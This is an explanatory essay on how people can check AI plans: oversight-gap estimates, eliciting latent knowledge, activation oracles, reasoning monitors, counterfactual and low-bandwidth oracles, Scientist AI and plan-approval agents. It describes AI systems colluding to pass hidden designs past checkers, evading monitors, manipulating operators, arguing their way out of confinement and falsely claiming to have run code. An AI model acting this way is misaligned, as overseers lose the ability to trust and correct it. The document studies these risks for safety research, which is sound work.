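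These results also raise doubts about an earlier success, in 2022, when people working with a language model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues found that on the factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model did worse. Many may simply have answered the questions they knew the answers to and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its users know.

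In 2025, Joshua Engels and his colleagues tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 10 points in 11 games. They had language models of different strengths play four games that test oversight, and used the results to estimate how often a system could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher. The estimates allow for intermediate systems, each overseeing the next.

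| Game | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden culprit | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames, in which one AI tries to escape another's control | 9.4% |

The last two games are the most similar to checking a plan, and they have the lowest estimates. Success in debate may also be less impressive than it looks. Stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters didn't make them do worse, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard. A stronger judge may just have known more of the answers. Judges would lose this advantage when checking a plan that none of them could have devised.

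### Would the helpers work together against the checker?

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't rely on very advanced AI systems to check each other, because the systems might cooperate instead. Suppose one system designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the system that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could hide instructions in the machines to build a new AI that would divide the universe between them. The checker would notice them, see that it would benefit, and approve the design. The offer would be in the design itself, so the two systems wouldn't need to exchange messages. They might also be able to examine each other's reasoning well enough to trust a promise, which people couldn't do.

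Training the two systems as rivals might not stop them from colluding. In a debate, one side's reward is the other's loss, but Yudkowsky doubts that a system's goals will match the rewards it received in training. If both systems would rather have half the universe than win a debate, the rules of the debate won't prevent them from cooperating.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who favours building advanced AI as many separate services, argued in 2022 that collusion of this kind is fragile. People can decide which systems take part and what information each one gets. They can use systems with different training and give them separate tasks, such as proposing plans, looking for flaws and predicting side effects. They can also erase a system's memory after each task and reward it for exposing a conspiracy. To collude, a system would then have to make an offer with no information about who would read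 it, and a single refusal could expose the scheme.

The strength of this reply depends on how different the systems are. Suppose each of ten critics has a 90% chance of joining a conspiracy. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a hundred critics, it falls below 0.003%. But if the critics are copies of one model, they will probably all make the same choice, and the chance stays near 90% however many there are. Adding one unrelated critic with an even chance of joining would halve it to about 45%. AI companies use similar methods and much of the same data, so systems from different companies may not be fully independent.

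The checker also has to recognise the honest critic. If nine critics praise a plan and one says it contains a hidden AI, a majority vote would approve the plan. The lone critic has to point to something the checker can confirm, such as a line of code. But Yudkowsky would expect a very capable designer to hide the AI where no person could recognise it. Drexler's approach therefore seems most promising for plans whose flaws people can understand once they see them.

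## Can the checker find out what the planner itself expects?

A checker who can't find the hidden AI in a design might still reject the design if told it was there. The planner could tell them, because a system capable of devising the design has probably predicted what the design will do. Suppose the planner truthfully reported that a second AI would be running on the old server a week after the move. The administrator could then decide whether they wanted that outcome without working out which of the 1,000 commands starts the second AI.

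The administrator can ask the planner what it expects to happen, but needs some reason to believe the answer. Researchers have therefore tried either to train systems to report their predictions or to read those predictions from the systems' internal workings.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs it. For each possible sequence of actions, the AI predicts what the security camera will show. It then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people.

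Some sequences stop the robber. Others let the robber leave with the diamond but put a convincing fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. All of these look equally good on video. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways to fool them.

To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the AI has to take the fake into account. The theft is then part of its *latent knowledge*, information it uses to make predictions but doesn't include in its output. Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, a part of the AI that draws on this knowledge to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter honestly answers no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

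### Two reporters that training can't tell apart

Developers can only train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves. They might let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and hope that a reporter trained on these cases will also be honest about harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The *direct translator* puts the AI's own prediction into human terms. If the AI keeps track of what is at every point in the building, the translator looks for the diamond among those points and reports where it is.
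- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from watching it.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No |
| A robber takes it and hangs a crooked photograph in front of the camera | No | No |
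| A robber replaces it with a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, which people can't label correctly because the fake fools them too. If some of these cases get into the training data by accident, training will favour the wrong reporter. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and a fake fools them in 20. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,980.

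One proposed remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator uses flaw 9 to hide a theft. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it was stolen and labels the video correctly. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong.

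The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter would notice flaw 9 and could answer every training question as well as the direct translator. But a very capable AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows. The reporter would then report that the diamond is safe, because no human observer could have worked out that it wasn't.

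AI assistants might teach the operator more physics, but training could still give the planner knowledge faster than the assistants could explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to protein folding, where a network that predicts how a protein folds might be much easier to train than one that can also explain why it folds that way.

ARC rejects a strategy as soon as it can describe one plausible case where the strategy fails, because it worries that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards with little warning. These counterexamples therefore don't show that training would usually produce the human simulator, and which reporter ordinary training would find is an open question. In 2021, ARC hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Researchers still use the same two reporters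 to describe the problem, as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

### A supervisor that shares the planner's internals

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano sketched a possible design in which a single network has two outputs. One proposes plans, and the other, the supervisor, answers questions about what those plans would do. Both learn from the same data, and training shapes the network's internal computation to serve both. If someone asked how turning on a machine would affect a room's temperature, the supervisor might give a 30% chance that it falls and a 70% chance that it stays the same. People would use such answers to decide how much to reward each plan.

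Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as accurate as the beliefs the planner acts on. He didn't expect the supervisor to predict everything correctly.

Alfour doubted that the supervisor would be well calibrated about dangerous plans. (When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 2% chance, about 2% of them happen.) He imagined a supervisor that reliably judges effects up to a day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, which the supervisor approves. Nobody could have trained the supervisor on examples of such plans and their outcomes, because that would require carrying out world-ending plans.

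Christiano replied that the planner wouldn't have had any practice either. If it learned to plan years ahead by reasoning better or making better predictions, the supervisor could use the same abilities. He also expected training to correct a supervisor that was consistently overconfident or underconfident.

This is a good reply to the worry that the supervisor would know less than the planner, but a weaker one to the worry that the supervisor wouldn't report what it knows. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans do harm, but people notice the harm in only five. A supervisor that gives each plan a 2% chance of harm is right, but training would push it towards 0.5%, because that fits the recorded results better. It would learn to predict what people notice, as the human simulator does. Christiano told Alfour that his own research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something and the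 supervisor doesn't use it.

Alfour also worried that the important knowledge might not stay inside the network. A planner that takes notes, uses other programs and builds successors becomes part of a larger system, and its beliefs may explain less and less of what that system does. Christiano thought people could evaluate a plan to build a successor the same way they evaluate any other plan. But both agreed that a network working with something as simple as pencil and paper could, in principle, cause a disaster that it doesn't represent internally. A supervisor that reads only the network would miss such a disaster.

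### What experiments have extracted

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small program, often just a weighted sum, that predicts some fact from them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a probe could predict whether a model's answer was correct, while the model's stated confidence gave almost no information about this. So a model's activations can hold useful information that its statements leave out. But training the probe required knowing which answers were correct, and nobody knows that for the perfect fake. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, researchers have also found signals related to truth without using labels. A checker would still need to establish whether such a signal tracks what is true or what people would call true.

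In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while concealing it. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various methods.

| Secret | How the model used it | Best results when the auditor asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gave hints about it | Low with every method |
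| An encoded instruction | Followed it, for example by replying in Polish | Over 90% |
| The user's gender | Adapted its advice | Over 90% |

The most effective methods worked through the model's text, without looking inside the model. One was to start the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let it finish the sentence. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, which may have worked because the model had learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. These methods did badly on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, but they improved notably when the researchers asked for it in another language.

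Reading the activations also helped, but less. When someone asks for a secret directly, the model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. This suggests a checker should read the planner's activations while the planner is working on the plan, as well as when it answers questions about the plan.

The auditor had an easier task than a plan checker would. The kind of secret was known in advance, the auditor had five guesses at the encoded instruction, and a random guess at gender is right half the time. The secrets also came from a single round of extra training, and more typical training methods might store them less accessibly. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports the group's first experiment, in which the only secret was a word and methods with and without access to the model's internals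 both worked. For the later tests, the researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training for the word and gender secrets. In an earlier draft without it, reading the activations had looked unrealistically effective.

A checker would find it more convenient to ask about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Such a model, called an *activation oracle*, learns from about a million examples of tasks such as working out a model's instructions or guessing the words that came just before the activations.

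Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the same kinds of secrets. The oracles identified 59% of the encoded instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals, and 21% of the secret words, compared with 4%. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle saw only the activations from a sentence containing a person's name. When asked for facts such as that person's favourite food, the oracle was right about 14% of the time with three open models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5.

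These results are evidence that the oracle can extract information that isn't in the text. But they are far too low for a checker to treat "no harm found" as reassurance, especially since the oracles often guess wrong and aren't trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports a later test of similar oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in oracles that have had extra training, where a particular concept can be present in the activations but the oracle can't put it into words.

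### An observer trained on checkable questions

The closest experiment to Christiano's sketch is *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, an extra role called the *observer*. The observer uses the same network as the assistant but answers questions in the third person about what the assistant will do next and why it replied as it did. The researchers rewarded or corrected these answers based on the assistant's actual behaviour or on traits they had secretly told the assistant to adopt.

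In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly reported that the assistant hadn't run the code.

The researchers compared the observer with other methods on five kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on software tasks. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

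| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be more honest | 0.864 |
| Another, more capable model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

Sharing the assistant's network seems to matter. Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The training also had an unexpected benefit, as the assistant scored 0.892 when asked directly afterwards. However, the observer scored 0.823 when it reasoned in writing before stating a probability, about the same as a much larger model reading the conversation.

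Even a score of 0.9 leaves a checker with a lot of work. A method with that score might flag 80% of bad plans and 15% of good ones. If ten plans in 1,000 are bad, it would flag eight of them, along with about 150 good plans, and miss the other two.

The experiment also avoids the hardest part of ARC's problem by training on questions whose answers people or programs can check. The observer learns to predict what the assistant does, and the researchers acknowledge that it may only be a good model of the assistant's behaviour. They didn't test whether it would report a fact about the world that the assistant uses but nobody can observe, such as the diamond being missing. Their test of whether the observer could detect cheating used only 40 examples, some of them harmless. They studied only one model, and it wasn't trained to pursue a hidden goal. If a planner had such a goal, an observer sharing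 its network might have it too. The researchers advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, which could teach it to evade the observer.

### When written reasoning reveals a purpose

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Reading it can be the easiest way for a checker to learn why a step is in the plan. A command that starts a helper program looks harmless in a list, but the planner might have written in its reasoning that the helper will keep running after the administrator shuts the planner down.

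Monitors that read this reasoning have caught cheating that wasn't visible from a model's actions alone. The reasoning is most informative when the model needs to write it down to do the task. Scott Emmons and his colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to evade a monitor in such cases. A scheme that requires the planner to compare 12 servers and calculate when each backup ends will probably leave traces in its notes. But deleting a backup to save time takes so little thought that the planner may never write down the reason.

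*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reviews research showing that a model's written reasoning often omits what led to its answer and may give a misleading justification. Monitors also become less reliable when a model knows that something is watching it. Cywiński and colleagues mention a case in which models used leaked test answers for coding problems without disclosing it. A suspicious purpose in the reasoning is therefore a good reason to stop a plan, but an innocent explanation is much weaker evidence in its favour.

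Written reasoning may also be becoming a worse source of evidence. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that lets a model repeat part of its internal computation before it writes the next word. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

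### What a truthful report would leave unsolved

If researchers found a way to train the direct translator, it would report the planner's wrong predictions as faithfully as its correct ones. The checker would still have to test assumptions, such as that the paint is safe.

The planner may also not have predicted what the checker needs to know. The vault's AI has to keep track of the diamond and the fake because they affect the picture on the camera. It has no such reason to work out whether a gas that stops the robber will also injure a guard in a room without cameras. If someone asked about the guard, the reporter might have nothing to translate, and the AI would have to make a new prediction.

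ARC limits its problem to clear questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues argue that truthful answers to such questions may be enough for people to use even very powerful AI safely. That is plausible for a stolen diamond or a second AI on the old server, because people would object as soon as they heard about either.

Other outcomes are hard to judge even with an accurate description. Suppose a planner proposes a new school system and truthfully reports that in 40 years people will be healthier and say they are happier, but will spend most of their free time talking to AI companions instead of each other. The checkers could understand and believe the whole report and still disagree about whether to approve the plan.

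## Is a system safer if it only answers questions or only does bounded tasks?

A plan, such as one for a new school system, seems harmless until somebody carries it out. Some AI designs therefore leave all action to people. Others let the system act, but only on orders it can finish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the terms "oracle", "tool", "genie" and "sovereign" for such designs in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

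| Design | What it does about the server move | Who acts | When people can check the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers a question, such as how long the copying will take | People | Before they act on the answer |
| Tool | Displays several ways to move the files, with the predicted results of each | People | Before they pick one |
| Task-directed system (genie) | Moves the files after the administrator approves its plan, then stops | The system | Before and during the move |
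| Sovereign | Decides for itself what the company needs and keeps working on it | The system | Only if it chooses to ask |

People have to check a sovereign before they switch it on, and they can only check its design, because its plans don't exist yet. The other types of system are less distinct from each other. An oracle that answers "Which commands should I run?" does much the same thing as a tool, and Arbital counts oracles as a kind of task-directed system.

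### Karnofsky's case for a tool

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting AI designed as a tool. His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps. The program compares several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like it can change a setting and see another. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because nothing in it depends on which route the driver takes.

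Karnofsky describes a tool as a program with two instructions:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user, including what the action would probably cause and which other actions scored well.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by what each does after working out the best action: a tool reports it to the user, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so they could run it as a tool. Neither of a tool's instructions is to change anything in the world, and he considered it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user deliberately.

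This is why he didn't regard a tool as an oracle. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either an AI with its own goals that people had confined, or one with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully, and a tool would need neither confinement nor such a goal.

He also considered whether a tool might do something dangerous to get better data. He answered that it would take its data as given. If more data would help, it could recommend collecting them and explain why, and people would decide whether to do so.

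### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied later that year that the two instructions leave out most of the difficulty. A planner can't score every possible action, so it has to invent good candidates. People needed 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. A planner that could improve on such work would have to do original research.

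The summary is also hard to write. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the complete answer is a tree of billions of positions. The tool has to leave out almost all of it, so it needs a rule for what to keep. Yudkowsky tried to state the rule more exactly, saying that the summary should bring the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences closer to the truth. To follow this rule, the tool has to know what the user believes and which consequences people care about, just as a planner did to move deafness to the top of the drug forecast.

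A small mistake in the rule can be serious. In an example from one of Karnofsky's readers, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will die soon whatever he does. He believes it and kills himself. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct. Scoring the summary by how well things turn out wouldn't fix this, because a false summary may sometimes lead to a better result than a true one.

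A later design by Eli, a participant in an online discussion, includes this knowledge explicitly. One part of the program interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. A simulator then generates perhaps millions of plans that would achieve the goal, and a model of the user ranks them. The design never executes a plan, but it needs a model of human preferences to choose what to display.

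Yudkowsky's reply is persuasive against the idea that a tool needs no notion of what people want, but less so against the claim that a tool is safer than an agent, which he may not have meant to dispute. In the comments on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky rejected the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. The commenter allowed for some difference in safety, but argued that calling a system a tool doesn't make its mathematics much easier to get right. In his full reply, Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't made much progress in working out exactly what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

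A program that stops after the summary at least gives people time to apply all the checks discussed so far and compare the best plan with the runners-up. If they notice that the cheapest paint is poisonous, they can reject the plan before anyone is hurt.

Reviewing a plan before it is carried out helps less when people can't judge what they are reading. A driver knows what matters about a route, so they can see that a detour through another country is silly. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* considers someone who asks an honest, carefully built oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan might still work by having some powerful agent take control of resources. The reader would have to recognise this, and might have to reject a great many such plans before reaching a good one.

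### Is a plan itself an action?

Showing someone a plan can change what they do, so a planner that only displays plans still affects the world. Whether it has an incentive to exploit that effect depends on whether it scores plans by what would happen if people carried them out or by what would happen if people read them.

Suppose the goal is to have every file on the new server by Friday. A careful plan has a 95% chance of success if the administrator carries it out, but it describes two days of slow service, so she has only a 60% chance of approving it. A hastier plan has a 90% chance of success and doesn't mention the slow service, so she has a 98% chance of approving it. If neither plan can be carried out without her approval, showing her the careful plan leads to success 57% of the time (0.95 × 0.60), and showing her the hasty one leads to success 88% of the time (0.90 × 0.98).

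A planner that scores plans by the effect of carrying them out proposes the careful plan. Her reaction isn't part of the score, so leaving out the slow service doesn't raise it. If the planner instead scores plans by the effect of displaying them, it proposes the hasty plan, and any wording that made her more likely to agree would raise the score.

In an online discussion of this question, one participant imagined asking a planner how to make as many paperclips as possible. The plan might begin with "manipulate the operators into thinking paperclips are the best thing ever", and people who read that line would not carry it out. Another participant objected that a competent planner would foresee this and never propose such a plan. That is true only if the planner takes the reader's reaction into account. Such a planner would be more dangerous, because the plan it wrote could itself manipulate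 the reader without containing any line that revealed this.

It is hard to ensure that a planner's calculations leave out how its recommendations will affect the people who read them. Karnofsky sketched his tool as a short program with a function that predicts the outcome of each action. A commenter on the repost pointed out that "outcome" could mean what happens if people take the action or what happens if the program recommends it. Programmers can choose between the two for a route finder because they write its scoring rule. They may not know which one a trained planner learned to calculate, because both can earn the same approval in training.

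### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Even a perfectly confined oracle can influence people through its answers, for example by bribing them, blackmailing them or pretending to be benevolent. In a few informal role-playing games, the person playing a confined AI often persuaded another player to release it.

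*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) therefore assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release earns it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then always give such an answer.

Their *counterfactual oracle* removes the incentive by separating the answers that people read from the answers that earn a reward. It works like this:

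1. Someone asks for a number that a program can later measure, such as next month's complaints from customers.
2. The oracle answers, but nobody sees the answer yet.
3. A random draw decides what happens next. Usually, say 99 times in 100, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. In the remaining case, an "erasure", nobody ever reads the answer. A program waits for the true number and rewards the oracle for being close to it.

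If F is the true number and o is the answer, the reward can be −(F − o)² after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, if nobody reads the forecast, there will be either 40 or 60 complaints with equal probability. Answering 50 gives an average penalty of 100, while answering 70 gives 500. The oracle does best by reporting the average it expects if nobody reads its answer. Writing a message designed to win its release would not increase its reward, because the reward depends on the answer only when nobody reads it.

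The forecast can be wrong when people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The most profitable company earned 25 if no forecast was published. If one was published, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. A perfectly trained oracle would therefore predict 25, but the company would earn 32.5 after the forecast was published. The network's errors fell to zero when the forecast was erased, but not when it was published.

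A counterfactual oracle is useful for warnings because it predicts what would happen if nobody received them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help them prevent what is predicted. The paper also proposes a version that erases answers only in the oracle's world model, so users never lose an answer.

The original design only works for questions whose answers a program can score, but people can ask many of them at once and the answers can be long. It suits a question such as how many cells will survive a laboratory test of a new drug. It is much less suited to vetting a dangerous plan, because to train the oracle on "How many people will this plan kill?", someone would have to carry out the plan after an erasure, without having read the forecast.

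The safety argument also holds only if the scoring program cannot be manipulated and the oracle pursues the reward its designers intended. The protection can also fail if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first may then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

The other design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answer can be. People list k allowed answers that they think are all safe to read, and the oracle picks one. Its choice can carry at most log₂ k bits of information, which is one bit for yes or no, three bits for eight plans, and ten bits for 1,024 options. A 100-character message of only letters and spaces can carry about 475 bits, which leaves far more room for persuasion.

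This oracle can't propose a plan beyond what people could have devised. It can identify which of eight plans they have already vetted is likely to work best, even if it can't explain why. If their vetting was sound and the oracle picks badly, they only miss out on a better plan.

An oracle's reward has to depend only on its next answer. Otherwise the oracle might use a series of harmless answers to build up a harmful message. Splitting a question between two oracles creates the same problem. If each can choose from 32 answers, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody has checked them all. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting a question safe only if people can verify and reward each part before asking for the next.

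People may not be able to tell whether the oracle chose the best option. If it is choosing from a list of research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding its choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. A company with many small offices could compare server plans in the same way.

Since people always read the answer, they should avoid questions where giving an answer can make it true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. For example, an oracle that names the faulty cable among ten doesn't change which cable is faulty. But an oracle asked which share will rise most may do best by naming one that investors will rush to buy once they hear the answer.

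### Systems that carry out bounded tasks

A task-directed system has less of this protection because it acts, but it can complete work that people couldn't do even with full instructions. Arbital gives several reasons to expect it to be safer than a sovereign, including that it can ask its user questions during the work as well as before it. If, while copying, the system finds a disk that nobody had mentioned, it can stop and ask, whereas an oracle's written plan would have had to anticipate the disk.

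A system that only does bounded tasks also doesn't need to be as capable as possible. If its task is to move files, it needs only enough ability to do that, whereas a sovereign with an endless goal has reason to keep improving itself. Once a bounded task is done, the system should gain nothing by working on it further, but this is harder to arrange than it sounds. Even if the whole goal is to paint one car, a planner could keep using resources to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, so designers have to limit the effort as well as the goal.

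Describing one task should also be easier than describing everything people value. The hope, according to Arbital, is that all this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

One variety, which Arbital calls a *behaviourist genie*, knows a lot about materials and machines but has little or no ability to model human minds. It would struggle to work out which wording makes an administrator say yes. But it also couldn't notice that a doctor hasn't considered deafness, so people would have to find more of the problems themselves.

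The main disadvantage of a task-directed system is the power it gives its users. They can abuse that power with every new order, whereas a sovereign's developers could abuse theirs while building it. If the administrator asks the system to copy a competitor's files, the plan may do exactly what she intends with no side effects, and she will approve it. Checking a plan against its user's wishes can't prevent this kind of misuse, so other people would need the power to refuse the plan. Oracles and tools have a milder version of this problem, because a user still has to carry out the harmful plan.

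### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose *Scientist AI*, a system similar to the oracle. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain what people do and write, not to imitate or please them. For example, a manufacturer might describe a paint as harmless because it is, or because the manufacturer wants to sell it.

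One of its uses would be to check other systems. A planner proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and the action goes ahead only if those probabilities are low enough. Suppose it has three theories about a new paint:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Chance of serious harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless once dry | 70% | 0.1% |
| Mildly poisonous | 25% | 0.4% |
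| Reacts with rainwater | 5% | 20% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.2%. If people accept at most 1%, the check blocks the paint, although the most likely theory alone would have allowed it. Bengio and some of the same colleagues studied a more cautious rule in 2024. It uses the theory with the highest product of probability and chance of harm, here the reaction with rainwater, so the estimated risk would be 20%.

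The system can avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by predicting what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, much like the counterfactual oracle. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems can become more deceptive when trained with more computing power.

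These are arguments for a research plan, not measurements of a working guardrail. In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the idea. How well such a system checked plans would still depend on whether any of its theories included how a paint does its damage, whether its concept of "harm" matched people's, and how hard a planner searched for plans that pass.

The system might also stop being harmless if people used it differently. A program could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, and then take that action. The combination would be an agent, even though the question-answering system itself had not changed.

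### The pull towards systems that act

A programmer could make this change just by replacing "summarise" with "carry out", as Karnofsky's two instructions show. Several of his readers thought people would do so because agents are faster and more convenient. They mentioned self-driving cars, autopilots and high-frequency trading, which would be of little use if they had to wait for a person. Yudkowsky added that most software already acts without a person's approval. For example, a computer reallocates its memory automatically, and a car applies stability control in a skid without waiting for the driver to agree.

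Bengio and colleagues report that the leading AI companies now focus on general-purpose agents that plan and act by themselves. The researchers therefore present their guardrail partly as a fallback for agents, if society builds them despite the risks.

Karnofsky had anticipated that developers might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also skip any slower safety method that researchers recommended, so the remedy was to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair answer to a critic who prefers a different safety method, but it doesn't make tools more competitive.

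His own proposal also let people reduce human review gradually. Once a review step had clearly worked, he thought people could let the system skip it when collecting data. A system administrator in the discussion of his post described doing something similar at work. He writes a program that answers a question, and when it does so reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He added that he had made many errors while learning to do this safely, and that he is still sometimes surprised.

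## What happens when people approve the plans of today's AI agents?

Many of today's AI agents draft a plan, wait for someone to approve it, and then carry it out. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, is one example. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows its plan as a short list of steps in ordinary language, such as finding the charger on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's website sells the official charger can rewrite that step before accepting the plan.

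Accepting the plan doesn't authorise every action in it. The developers label each kind of action by whether people can undo it. Uploading a file always needs separate permission, while scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or order a pizza, so a language model judges whether to ask for permission. If the agent later decides it needs a new plan, it asks the user to approve that too.

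Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, is a widely used commercial product. In its "plan mode", the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, but normally can't edit the code until the user approves a plan. Anthropic's documentation explains that the user can open the plan in a text editor and change it, then choose one of these:

- approve the plan and review each edit separately;
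- approve the plan and switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions;
- keep planning, and tell the agent what to change.

A user who picks auto mode may see no further requests, because the second model usually decides in their place. In recent versions, new sessions start in auto mode unless the user or their company has chosen another mode.

### People trust plans that look right

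He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied whether people improve an agent's results when they can edit its plans or correct its actions. They had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent's plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. One group could edit the plans, another could correct the agent's actions as it worked, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

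The table shows how often the agent reached a correct result when people could not intervene and when they could change both the plan and the actions.

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Involvement in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 82% |
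| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 56% |

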